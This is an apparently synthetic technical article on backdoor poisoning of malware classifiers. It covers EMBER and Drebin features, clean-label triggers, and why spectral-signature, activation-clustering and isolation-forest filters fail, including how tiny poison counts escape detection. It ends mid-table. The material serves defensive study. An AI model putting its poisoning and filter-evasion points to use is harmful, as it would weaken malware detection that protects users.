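# Why backdoor filters built for images fail on malware feature vectors

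## Malware feature vectors, clean-label backdoors and how a filter is scored

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning classifier usually works through the training data. The attacker plants samples that share a chosen pattern, the trigger, and the model learns to treat that pattern as a sign of one class. The model behaves much as it did before on ordinary inputs, but it tends to assign inputs that carry the trigger to the attacker's class, whatever else they contain. One defence is to filter the training set by giving every sample a suspicion score, deleting the most suspicious ones, and retraining on the rest.

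Three such filters recur in the research. Spectral signatures score samples along a direction in which the data vary unusually, activation clustering splits a class into groups and discards the small one, and isolation forests pick out samples that a few random cuts separate from the rest. Researchers designed the first two for neural networks that classify images, while the third is a general-purpose anomaly detector. Malware classifiers take different inputs from image classifiers and often use a different kind of model, and both differences affect whether a filter can work.

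### From a Windows file to an EMBER vector

Windows programs come as Portable Executable (PE) files, which contain headers that tell the operating system how to load the program, followed by sections of code and data. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released feature records for 1.1 million PE files, along with the code that turns each record into numbers. They published features instead of the files because copyright law often prevents people from sharing benign programs.

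The extraction reads counts, sizes and dates from the file without running the program. Anderson and Roth's example record describes a 33,334-byte file with 41 imported functions, a header timestamp from April 2013, and 170 printable strings averaging about eight characters. The record also contains two histograms. The first gives the share of the file taken up by each of the 256 possible byte values. The second, built by sliding a 2,048-byte window along the file, shows which byte values occur at which level of entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look.

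Names are harder to encode because there is no limit to the functions a program might import. EMBER uses feature hashing, in which a hash function assigns each name to one of a fixed number of bins and the vector records what lands in each bin. Pairs of library and function share 1,024 bins, so unrelated functions can end up in the same column. EMBER also assigns section sizes to bins by hashing the section name, so a hashed column can hold a number in the billions.

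The first version of the vector had 2,351 columns. The 2018 version has 2,381, because it adds 30 for the data directories, the header entries that point to such things as imports, resources and certificates. Connors and Sarkar (2022), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, list the size of each group and its extreme values:

| Feature group | Columns | Contents | Smallest value | Largest value |
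| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte histogram | 256 | Share of each byte value | 0 | just under 1 |
| Byte-entropy histogram | 256 | Byte values by local entropy | 0 | just under 1 |
| Strings | 104 | Counts, lengths, character shares | 0 | 61.7 million |
| General | 10 | File size, counts, yes/no flags | 0 | 8.6 billion |
| Header | 62 | Timestamp, versions, sizes, hashed descriptors | −2 | 4.3 billion |
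| Sections | 255 | Mostly hashed sizes and entropies | −4.3 billion | 6.2 billion |
| Imports | 1,280 | Hashed library and function names | −882,858 | 83,917 |
| Exports | 128 | Hashed function names | −2,288 | 308 |
| Data directories | 30 | Sizes and addresses | 0 | 4.3 billion |

More than half the columns are hashed imports.

*Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) describes the 2018 release of EMBER as having 600,000 labelled training files, half of them benign. Any filter has to find the poisoned files among those 300,000 benign ones. EMBER's labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines. For the original release, Anderson and Roth labelled a file benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did, which they say makes the dataset relatively easy.

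EMBER remains a common benchmark. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses a classifier trained on the 2018 files. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), contains 3.2 million files in six formats, collected between September 2023 and December 2024, and widens the vector to 2,568 columns. The new columns include data on code-signing certificates and 88 kinds of error or warning that arise when software parses a file. EMBER2024 counts a file as malware if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, a lower threshold than EMBER's, so it should contain more borderline cases.

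### From an Android app to a Drebin vector

For Android, *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) builds a vector from an app's manifest, the declaration file that every Android app must include, and its disassembled code. None of the vector's features are measurements. The manifest provides the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. The code provides calls that need a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often turn up in malware, and network addresses.

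Every distinct string in the collection becomes a column. An app gets a 1 in that column if it contains the string and a 0 if it does not. The collection of 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones produced roughly 545,000 columns. The strings are not hashed, so each column keeps its meaning, such as "requests permission to send text messages".

Nearly every entry is zero, because the columns include component names and web addresses from every developer in the collection, while an app contains only its own strings. Removing columns still leaves the vectors mostly zeros. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the 10,000 most useful columns of a Drebin-style dataset, and the average benign app had only 49.5 non-zero entries. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) cut theirs to 1,507 columns, with an average of 41 features per app. This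 second dataset is denser, but about 97% of its entries are still zero. Both teams used newer apps than Arp and colleagues did, so "Drebin" in this literature often means the feature format rather than the original collection.

### The models that read these vectors

The usual model on EMBER is LightGBM, a fast version of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree tests a file's features against a series of thresholds, such as a certain file size or number of imported functions, and outputs a number. In training, each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model then scores a file by adding up the outputs of all its trees. Anderson and Roth's baseline had 100 trees with 31 leaves each. It detected about 93% of malware while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign files.

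Drebin's original model is a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature *s* a weight *w<sub>s</sub>*. Because the entries are zeros and ones, an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, and the model classifies the app as malware if that sum exceeds a threshold. Arp and colleagues detected 94% of malware with this model at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Small neural networks are the third option on both kinds of data. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, trained one with four densely connected layers on EMBER. Yang and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 1,024 units for Android. Severi and colleagues' network was slightly more accurate than their LightGBM model, with false alarms on 0.67% of benign files compared with 1.12% for LightGBM. Accuracy alone gives a vendor little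 reason to prefer one over the other, so a filter that needs a neural network can't be used on a large share of real classifiers.

### How poison gets into the training set

A security company cannot produce its own training data. Severi and colleagues estimate that it needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. The benign files are harder to supply because they have to cover custom in-house programs, many versions of popular software and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore use files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can upload them. They also collect files from their customers' machines, and have to keep doing so because malware changes and the classifier needs regular retraining.

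Tian and colleagues doubt that a vendor could restrict itself to benign software of known origin, because the model needs a large volume of files. Checking the outside files by hand is also hard. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a cat, but establishing that nobody has tampered with security data can take complex analysis by domain experts, as Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*.

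However, the platform's antivirus engines choose the label, so an attacker who uploads malware cannot mark it benign. This pushes attacks on malware classifiers towards clean-label poisoning. The attacker takes a benign program, alters it so that its features carry the trigger, and uploads it. The engines find nothing malicious because the program is still benign. The vendor then trains on correctly labelled benign files that share the trigger, and the model learns to treat it as evidence that a file is harmless. Later the attacker releases malware that carries the trigger. When Severi and colleagues (2020) scanned their altered benign files with two commercial antivirus products, no file's label changed.

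If *F* is the model the vendor would have trained on clean data and *F<sub>b</sub>* the poisoned one, the attacker wants *F<sub>b</sub>*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) for every ordinary file *x*, and *F<sub>b</sub>*(*x′*) = benign for every piece of malware *x′* that carries the trigger. The first condition hides the attack, because the vendor's usual accuracy tests come back normal.

Re-checking labels does not help the defender, because the labels are correct. All the poisoned files are labelled benign, so a filter can ignore the files labelled malware. But benign software is extremely varied, so a few thousand odd files do not stand out as they might among pictures of stop signs.

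Papers measure the strength of a backdoor in two easily confused ways. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rate as the share of malware that the clean model detects but the poisoned model calls benign once the trigger is added. Accuracy on triggered malware is the complement, the share that the poisoned model still detects, so a low number means a strong attack. With 6,000 poisons, 1% of the training set, and an attacker who could set any feature, Severi and colleagues (2020) pushed LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware below 3%. When they limited the attacker to the 17 features that they could change independently in a working Windows file, the same number of poisons left accuracy between 56% and 83%, depending on the trigger. The realistic attack is much weaker, so it matters which of the two a filter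 was tested against.

### Four kinds of trigger

Many of these triggers start from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. For one file, SHAP writes the model's raw score as a baseline plus one contribution per feature:

score = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>M</sub>

Each feature's contribution, φ, is the average change in the classifier's output when that feature is added to the possible sets of other features, a rule taken from cooperative game theory. A positive φ pushes the output towards "malware" and a negative one towards "benign". Summing each feature's absolute φ over many files ranks the features by influence, and a defender can compute this ranking as easily as an attacker can.

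The most direct trigger sets the most influential features to rare values. The attacker picks each value separately, often choosing one that hardly any file has. The training data then contains little contrary evidence, so the model learns the association readily. But the resulting files look like nothing else in the data. Severi and colleagues (2020) found that after three or four features were chosen independently, no untouched file matched the trigger.

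By contrast, their **"Combined" strategy** selects common, benign-leaning values that already occur together in real benign files. Hundreds or thousands of clean files could match a Combined trigger of up to 32 features. The trigger has to stand out against those files, and on LightGBM it was the weakest of the three that Severi and colleagues tried under the 17-feature limit.

Tian and colleagues place triggers in **sparsely populated regions**. They choose features whose values fall within one narrow range for almost all files, pick a value outside that range where few files lie, and plant it in benign files that are atypical of their class. This resembles the rare-value trigger, except that the features need not be important to the clean model, so a filter that examines only important features could miss it. On an EMBER neural network, 30 poisoned files, or 0.01% of the benign files, reduced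 accuracy on triggered malware to below 1%. However, this attacker could also set features freely, and triggers prepared on a neural network transferred poorly to LightGBM, so 30 files may not be enough against other classifiers.

Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own, so Yang and colleagues designed a trigger that protects a single family. It works only in combination with traits that the family's members already share. For one Android family, Leadbolt, 93% of triggered samples passed as benign, compared with 9% of other malware carrying the same trigger. Averaging over all malware would make it look as if the backdoor had mostly failed.

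Results can vary widely within each of these types. Utomo and colleagues used the same trigger features on EMBER 2018 and changed only their values. When randomly chosen benign files carried the trigger, the attack success rate ranged from 6% to 78%.

### Scoring a filter

Suppose the benign part of a training set holds *P* poisoned files and *B* clean ones, and a filter removes *p* of the former and *b* of the latter. Three ratios describe the result:

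- Poison recall is *p*/*P*, the share of the poison that the filter removes.
- The false-removal rate is *b*/*B*, the share of clean benign files that it removes.
- Precision is *p*/(*p* + *b*), the share of the removed files that were really poisoned.

Recall means little without the false-removal rate, because a filter that deletes everything has perfect recall. The natural baseline is random deletion. If 15% of the benign files are deleted at random, 15% of the poison is deleted too, on average, so recall equals the false-removal rate. A filter is better than random deletion only to the extent that its recall exceeds its false-removal rate.

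Precision depends on one more thing, which is how much poison there was to begin with. In terms of odds,

*p*/*b* = (recall ÷ false-removal rate) × (*P*/*B*)

The first factor depends on the filter and the second on the attack. A filter with 100% recall and a false-removal rate of 3.7% on 300,000 clean benign files removes poisoned files at 27 times the rate of clean ones, whereas a random filter would remove both at the same rate.

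| | 6,000 poisons | 30 poisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisons removed | 6,000 | 30 |
| Clean files removed | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| Precision | 35% | 0.27% |
| Files removed per poison found | 2.9 | 371 |
| Precision of random deletion | 2% | 0.01% |

The filter is equally good in both columns. In the first, about one in three of the removed files is poisoned, so an analyst who opens them would soon notice what the poisoned ones have in common. In the second, the analyst has to open an average of 371 removed files to find each poisoned one. The number of removed files wouldn't raise an alarm either, because the filter removes 11,130 files from the poisoned set and would have removed 11,100 from a clean one.

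The 3.7% comes from an experiment by Severi and colleagues (2020), whose table lists 11,184 benign files removed by an isolation forest that caught all 6,000 poisons. Judging by the table's other rows, that count appears to include the poisons, in which case the filter removed only 5,184 clean files, or a little under 2%. Even at that lower rate, precision against 30 poisons would be below 1%.

How much low precision hurts depends on what happens to the removed files. If the vendor deletes them and retrains, it loses 3.7% of the benign data in either case, which may be acceptable with 300,000 files. The harm is probably greater than that figure suggests, though, because an anomaly filter removes unusual programs first, and those are the ones a classifier most needs in its training data to avoid false alarms on them later. Severi and colleagues (2024) stress that false alarms are expensive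 for security vendors because they interrupt customers' work and usually call for a prompt investigation.

High recall can also be misleading. A filter that catches 99% of 6,000 poisons leaves 60 in the training set, twice the number that Tian and colleagues needed with their best-placed triggers. The only way to find out whether those 60 files keep a particular backdoor working is to retrain on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate again.

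## How the three filters work and what separation they need

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need a neural network, which the defender trains on the suspect data. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer classifies the sample from the final hidden layer's activations. The two filters look for poison in this hidden-layer representation of each training sample. An isolation forest needs no network and works on any table of numbers.

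### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. Take all the samples with one label and record the representation *R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) of each.
3. Subtract the class average *R̄* from every representation.
4. Stack the results into a matrix and find its top singular vector *v*, the direction along which the samples spread out most.
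5. Give each sample the score *τ<sub>i</sub>* = ((*R*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, do the same for every other class, and retrain from scratch.

The defender must guess the number of poisons, because the procedure removes 1.5 times that number of images from each class. With 250 poisons among 5,000 clean images, a correct guess removes 375 images per class. Even if the procedure catches every poison, it also discards 125 clean images from the poisoned class and 375 from every other class.

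The poison should stand out along *v* because training amplifies the trigger. In the attacks that Tran and colleagues studied, a poisoned image might show an aeroplane but carry the label "bird". Only the trigger supports that label, so the network learns to respond strongly to the trigger, which separates the poisoned images from the real birds.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how large that push has to be. Suppose a share *ε* of a class is poison, with *ε* below one half. Let Δ be the difference between the mean of the clean samples and the mean of the poisoned ones, and suppose that neither group has a variance above *σ*² in any direction. If

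‖Δ‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*,

then some cut-off exists such that less than a share *ε* of the clean samples score above it and less than a share *ε* of the poisons score below it. At *ε* = 2%, that means a poison recall above 98% with a false-removal rate below 2%.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, which records its variance in every direction:

Σ = (1 − *ε*)Σ<sub>clean</sub> + *ε*Σ<sub>poison</sub> + *ε*(1 − *ε*)ΔΔ<sup>T</sup>

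The last term is the variance that the poison adds because its mean differs from the clean mean. When the gap meets the lemma's condition, this term is larger than any variance within the two groups, so *v* must have a sizeable component along Δ. The group means are then at least 2*σ*/√*ε* apart along *v*. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction *ε* of each group lies more than *σ*/√*ε* from its mean, so the groups hardly overlap.

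However, the score measures distance from the average of the whole class, which the poison has shifted. Along *v*, the distance from that average is *ε* times the gap between the two group means for the clean mean, and 1 − *ε* times the gap for the poisoned mean. The poisoned mean is therefore farther away by 1 − 2*ε* times the gap. The published proof omits this factor, which is harmless when poison is rare, since the constant 6 still suffices up to about *ε* = 5%. But at *ε* = 50% the difference is zero, and the score can't separate the groups however far apart they are.

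The required gap grows as the poison gets rarer. The table gives it in multiples of *σ*. The second column, 1/√(*ε*(1 − *ε*)), is the gap at which the variance added by the poison equals the largest variance that the clean samples could have in any direction. The third, √(6/*ε*), is the larger gap at which the lemma's guarantee holds.

| Poisoned share of the class | Gap at which the poison's variance reaches *σ*² | Gap that the lemma requires |
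| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.3*σ* | 7.7*σ* |
| 2% (6,000 in 300,000) | 7.1*σ* | 17*σ* |
| 0.4% (20 in 5,000) | 16*σ* | 39*σ* |
| 0.1% (300 in 300,000) | 32*σ* | 77*σ* |
| 0.01% (30 in 300,000) | 100*σ* | 245*σ* |

The lemma gives a sufficient condition, so a filter can succeed with a smaller gap. But both columns grow with 1/√*ε*, so the trend isn't just an effect of conservative constants. Cutting the poison from 6,000 files to 30 multiplies the gap the lemma requires by about 14.

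The version of the lemma for a finite training set is stricter. It raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires the number of samples, *n*, to be at least some multiple of *d* log *n*/*ε*, where *d* is the length of the representation, so the number of poisons must be at least the same multiple of *d* log *n*. Tran and colleagues do not specify the multiple, but 30 poisons are unlikely to be enough for a layer with hundreds of units.

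If the gap is too small, *v* can follow natural variation within the class instead, and the filter removes the samples at the extremes of that variation. This can be worse than deleting samples at random. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which all the poison sits at one point but projects close to the clean centre. Removing the highest-scoring samples then removes only clean ones, which raises the poisoned share of the remainder.

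The same paper shows that the obvious fix, rescaling the data so that it varies equally in all directions, also fails. The poison contributes to the variance used for the rescaling, so its direction no longer stands out afterward. The paper instead proposes rescaling with a covariance estimate that a minority of poisoned samples can't distort much.

### The original results on images

Tran and colleagues tested their filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They marked images from one class with a single pixel or a small shape, gave them another class's label, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. Before filtering, the networks put between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images in the attacker's class. After one round of filtering and retraining, this rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on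 clean data.

The filter worked best against the most effective backdoors. When at least 97% of triggered images fooled the network, at most four poisons survived the filter. In the weakest attack, 74% of triggered images fooled the network and 57 of the 250 poisons survived. This fits the idea that the network has to learn the trigger well before the filter can find it.

Tran and colleagues also published enough statistics to roughly estimate the gap in two of their attacks. Assuming 500 poisons, as in their plots, the shift in the class average after adding the poison implies gaps of about 4.0*σ* and 5.6*σ*. At that share of poison, the lemma requires 8.1*σ* and the lower threshold is 3.5*σ*. At most seven of 500 poisons survived in any of their tests on this type of network, so the lower threshold seems the better guide to when the filter starts to work.

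In the pixels themselves, the signal was too weak for the same procedure to detect. Photographs of birds differ from one another in so many pixels that a small mark adds almost nothing to the total variance. The separation appeared only after the network had learned to amplify the mark. Even in the learned representation, the two groups overlapped substantially on simpler scores such as the length of the vector.

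The filter also worked on a varied class in these tests. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and poisoned it with images of cars labelled as pets, the filter removed all the poisoned images.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the suspect data and collecting the last hidden layer's activations for one class. They then reduce each list of activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as components that are as statistically independent as possible. Distances become less informative in thousands of dimensions, so this step makes the grouping more reliable. Using six or fourteen components gave much the same results.

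Next, *k*-means clustering splits the class in two. It places two centres among the samples, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the groups settle. This always produces two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a test to decide if one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Relative size.** If the defender expects at most 15% of a class to be poison, a cluster with 15% of the samples or fewer is suspicious. Clean classes tend to split more evenly.
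- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer samples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that the class really does consist of two groups, in which case the smaller is suspicious.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender retrains without the cluster and has the new model classify it. Let *l* be the number of samples that get their given label and *p* the number that get the most common other label. A ratio *l*/*p* below 1 marks the cluster as poison.

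All three filters were applied to ten classes from three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (LISA) and film reviews. Each class had a clean version and a poisoned one.

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio *l*/*p* | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315 |

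The reclassification test gave by far the clearest result, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. The silhouette scores overlap, and the sizes nearly meet.

For this filter, too, the separation came mostly from the network. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, well below the 90% that calling every image clean would have achieved. With 33% poison, the raw-pixel result rose to 90.8%.

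Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether the clusters would separate by digit, but they still separated poisoned images from clean ones. They suggest this is because the network had to learn to distinguish a 7 from a 6, but not a 7 from an 8, since those now had the same label. A poisoned 6 labelled "7 or above" still activates the network partly like a 6, so its activations lie apart from those of the rest of its labelled class.

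This explanation and the reclassification test both depend on the label being wrong. The new model, trained without the poison, classifies a poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign. In a clean-label attack on a malware classifier, the removed files are benign, so the new model should classify most of them as benign. The ratio *l*/*p* would then be high, and the poisoned cluster would pass the test.

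Rare poison is also hard to separate with *k*-means, which tends to find the split that most reduces the average squared distance between samples and their cluster centres. Splitting off the poison reduces this average by *ε*(1 − *ε*)‖Δ‖². Cutting a clean class in half reduces it by (2/π)*σ*², or about 0.64*σ*², if the class has a bell-shaped spread. If the components keep their original scale, the poison therefore gets its own cluster only when the gap exceeds roughly 0.8*σ*/√(*ε*(1 − *ε*)). That is 5.7*σ* for 6,000 poisoned files in 300,000 and 80*σ* for 30. With a smaller gap, the two clusters are likely to be two halves of the clean data.

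### Where the neural filters fail on mislabelled images

Later tests on images gave less consistent results. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well in feature space when the trigger is a single pixel.

Too much poison can also hide an attack. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026), a small single-author study, retested both filters on mislabelled images. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught 92% of the poison when it made up 1% of the training set and 96% at 5%. At 10% it caught none in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. The spectral score did little better than chance, with a randomly chosen poisoned image outscoring a randomly chosen clean one 54.5% of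 the time.

All of that poison went into one class, so 10% of the training set was half of the target class. Tamang's version of activation clustering discards the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, and Tamang suggests that this rule blocked the detection. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral failure, but the 1 − 2*ε* factor is a likely reason. At *ε* = 50%, the clean and poisoned groups lie equally far from the class average, so the squared score ranks them alike.

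Control runs on unpoisoned data measure a filter's false-removal rate. In two of five such runs on CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged about 3% of the training images. It flagged nothing in the other three, which differed only in the random seed. A defender who trains one network and sees 3% of the data flagged can't tell from that number alone whether there has been an attack.

### Isolation forests

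Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection with trees, sets out the standard algorithm:

1. Draw a random subsample of the data, often 256 samples.
2. Choose a feature at random, then a cut value at random between that feature's smallest and largest values in the subsample.
3. Send the samples on each side of the cut down separate branches. Repeat on each branch until a sample is alone, the remaining samples are identical, or the tree reaches a depth limit.
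4. Build many such trees and average the number of cuts on a sample's path. Call this average *E*[*h*(*x*)].

The anomaly score is

*s*(*x*) = 2<sup>−*E*[*h*(*x*)]/*c*</sup>,

where *c* is the average path length to expect for a subsample of that size. For 256 samples, *c* is about 10.2. A sample that takes four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores.

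Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that isolation forest effectively detects geometrically isolated points. But poisons that share a trigger may not be isolated, because they lie close to one another.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, worked out what company does when the data have a single feature. For sorted values *x*<sub>1</sub> < … < *x<sub>n</sub>*, the expected number of cuts needed to isolate the leftmost value is

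*h*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*j*=2…*n*</sub> (*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>j−1</sub>*)/(*x<sub>j</sub>* − *x*<sub>1</sub>).

Each term is the chance that a cut lands in one particular gap before any cut lands closer to *x*<sub>1</sub>. A value in the middle has a similar sum for each side. As an illustration, take a subsample of 256 values spaced one unit apart, except that the poisons lie beyond a gap of 100 units at one end. The formula gives these path lengths:

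| Poisons among the 256 values | Cuts to isolate a poison | Cuts to isolate the clean value at the far end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 4.3–5.2 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 6.0–9.4 | 6.4 |

A single poison is easy to find, and five are still detectable. With 50, nearly every poison takes more cuts to isolate than the most extreme clean value, so the filter would remove that clean value first. In general, Zheng and colleagues show that the gap needed to detect a whole cluster at the edge of the data grows with the square of the number of points in the cluster.

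An isolation forest therefore works better when poison is rare, while the two neural filters work worse. Subsampling also helps the forest, because only the poisoned files in a subsample can crowd each other. If 2% of 300,000 files are poisoned, a subsample of 256 contains about five of them. If only 30 files are poisoned, roughly one subsample in 40 contains any. A poisoned file outside the subsample follows the same path as the clean files nearest to it, so the forest can still flag it only if it lies where clean files are scarce.

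These calculations are only a rough guide to real data. Zheng and colleagues found that their formula fails with as few as two features, and an EMBER vector has 2,381.

### Correctly labelled poison on images

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels. Each poisoned image looked like the target class it belonged to, but changes too small to notice gave it internal features close to those of triggered images from another class. The trigger never appeared in the training data. Across ten pairs of ImageNet classes, the attack reduced average accuracy on triggered images from 99% to 44%.

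For each pair, the target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. Saha and colleagues specified which class to filter and removed the 135 images with the highest scores, or 15% of the class.

| Class pairs | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Poison recall | False-removal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight of the ten | 0 | 135 | 0% | 17% |
| One | 8 | 127 | 8% | 16% |
| One | 55 | 80 | 55% | 10% |
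| Random deletion, on average | 15 | 120 | 15% | 15% |

In nine of the ten pairs, deleting images at random would have worked better than the filter. Over all ten, the filter removed 63 of 1,000 poisons, compared with an expected 150 for random deletion. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images of the target class. Recall of zero also suggests that the top direction followed some natural variation along which the poisons were unusually close to the average, as in the constructed case above.

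Malware features can't have caused this failure, since the data were photographs. Correct labels are a plausible cause, because they let the network classify a poisoned image from its ordinary content, which reduces the training pressure to amplify anything else. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) similarly reports that clustering and spectral filters can expose the mismatch between a mislabelled image and its label, but that clean-label poison lies on or near the legitimate data and defeats plain spectral filters.

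The experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels, though. In their main set-up, Saha and colleagues took a network already trained on clean images and retrained only its final layer. Because the hidden layers stayed frozen, the representation could not amplify the poison, and spectral signatures rely on that amplification. A network trained from scratch on the same images might have separated the poisoned ones from the clean ones better. A working backdoor must also leave some trace in the network, because the network's response to the trigger has to outweigh its response to everything else in the input. That trace may be small compared with the natural variation of the class.

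Clean-label attacks can also succeed with very little poison. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an attack that needs only 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images to fool a network on up to 96% of triggered inputs. None of the 19 defences they tried consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful. Twenty images are 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class, and at that share the separability lemma requires a gap of 39*σ*.

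Correct labels also make an isolation forest somewhat less effective, even though it needs no neural network. A stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit sign differs from the others in shape, colour and lettering, and random cuts on any of these features can help isolate it. A correctly labelled benign program that carries a trigger may be unusual only in the few features the attacker changed.

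## What mixed scales and sparse binary values do to the filters

Boosted trees have no hidden layer to examine, so the simplest option for a vendor that uses them is to run the filters on the feature vectors themselves. Tran and colleagues found that this failed on photographs, where ordinary differences between images obscured a small mark. Pixels at least share one scale, and most vary from image to image. EMBER's columns, however, range from fractions of a byte histogram to dates in seconds, and most of Drebin's columns are zero for almost every app.

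### How sparse the features are

In *Density Boosts Everything*, Tian, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity with the variation ratio. They divided a column's range into five equal segments, found the share of files in the fullest segment, and subtracted it from 1. A ratio of 0.01 means that 99% of files fall in the same fifth of the range. Only 287 of EMBER's 2,381 columns had a ratio of at least 0.01, and 64 reached 0.1.

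A low ratio can arise in two ways. Some columns have the same value, often zero, in nearly every file. Others have a long tail, in which a few huge values stretch the range so far that the ordinary files all fall in the lowest segment. For example, the number of registry references is small for most files but exceeds 1,600 for a few. Tian and colleagues (2023) report that most EMBER features span a very large range and roughly follow a power law.

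Columns from the byte and byte-entropy histograms often have more than 100,000 distinct values, because each entry is a fraction that depends on the exact contents of the file. Nearly every value in these columns is rare, so a filter can't treat a rare value as suspicious.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculated the same ratio for seven standard non-security datasets on subjects such as electricity and credit. These had 8 to 54 columns and were much less sparse than EMBER or Drebin.

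In their Drebin-style dataset, only 682 of 640,008 columns appeared in at least 1% of apps. The 2023 study's full feature set was larger, with about 2.4 million columns. Of these, 94% were names of app components, or about eight distinct names per app in the collection. In the data that Tian and colleagues (2023) used for their density tests, 968 columns appeared in at least 1% of apps, 298 in at least 4%, and 78 in at least 16%.

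The 2025 study found that rare features disproportionately influenced the decisions of a support vector machine trained on Drebin features. A defender who ignores rare features may therefore miss part of what the model has learned.

### Raw EMBER values

The calculations from here on use simplified data to illustrate how these properties affect the filters. They are not measurements of EMBER or Drebin.

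Suppose the header timestamps of the benign files have a standard deviation of five years. EMBER records timestamps in seconds, so the standard deviation is about 160 million and the variance is about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Suppose also that file sizes have a standard deviation of 5 million bytes, for a variance of 2.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The 256 columns of the byte histogram add up to 1 for each file, so their combined variance cannot exceed 1.

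Spectral signatures score files along the direction of greatest variance, which among these columns is almost exactly the timestamp axis. Even if dates and file sizes were perfectly correlated, that direction would lie within two degrees of the timestamp axis. The score is then close to the squared difference between a file's date and the average, so the filter removes the files with the earliest and latest timestamps. These include any file whose build tool wrote a meaningless date. In the real data, another column with large values, such as a hashed section size, might dominate instead, with much the same result.

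A trigger that changes a count by 1,000 in 2% of the files adds about 20,000 to the variance, which is less than a trillionth of what the timestamp contributes. To match the timestamp's variance, a trigger in 2% of the files would have to move the date by about 36 years, or 7.1 standard deviations. A filter that uses raw values can therefore detect a trigger that makes an extreme change to one of the columns with the largest values, but it misses nearly all other triggers.

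Clustering on raw values has the same weakness. The distance between two files is mostly the difference between their dates, so *k*-means would tend to split the class into older and newer programs.

### Standardised values

The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a variance of 1, and the choice of units no longer matters. Utomo and colleagues standardised their features before running the filters.

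Standardising creates a new problem for rare values. If a yes/no feature has prevalence *p*, meaning that a share *p* of the files have it, its mean is *p* and its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The standardised value of a "yes" is

(1 − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*).

| Prevalence of the feature | Standardised value of a "yes" | Contribution to squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
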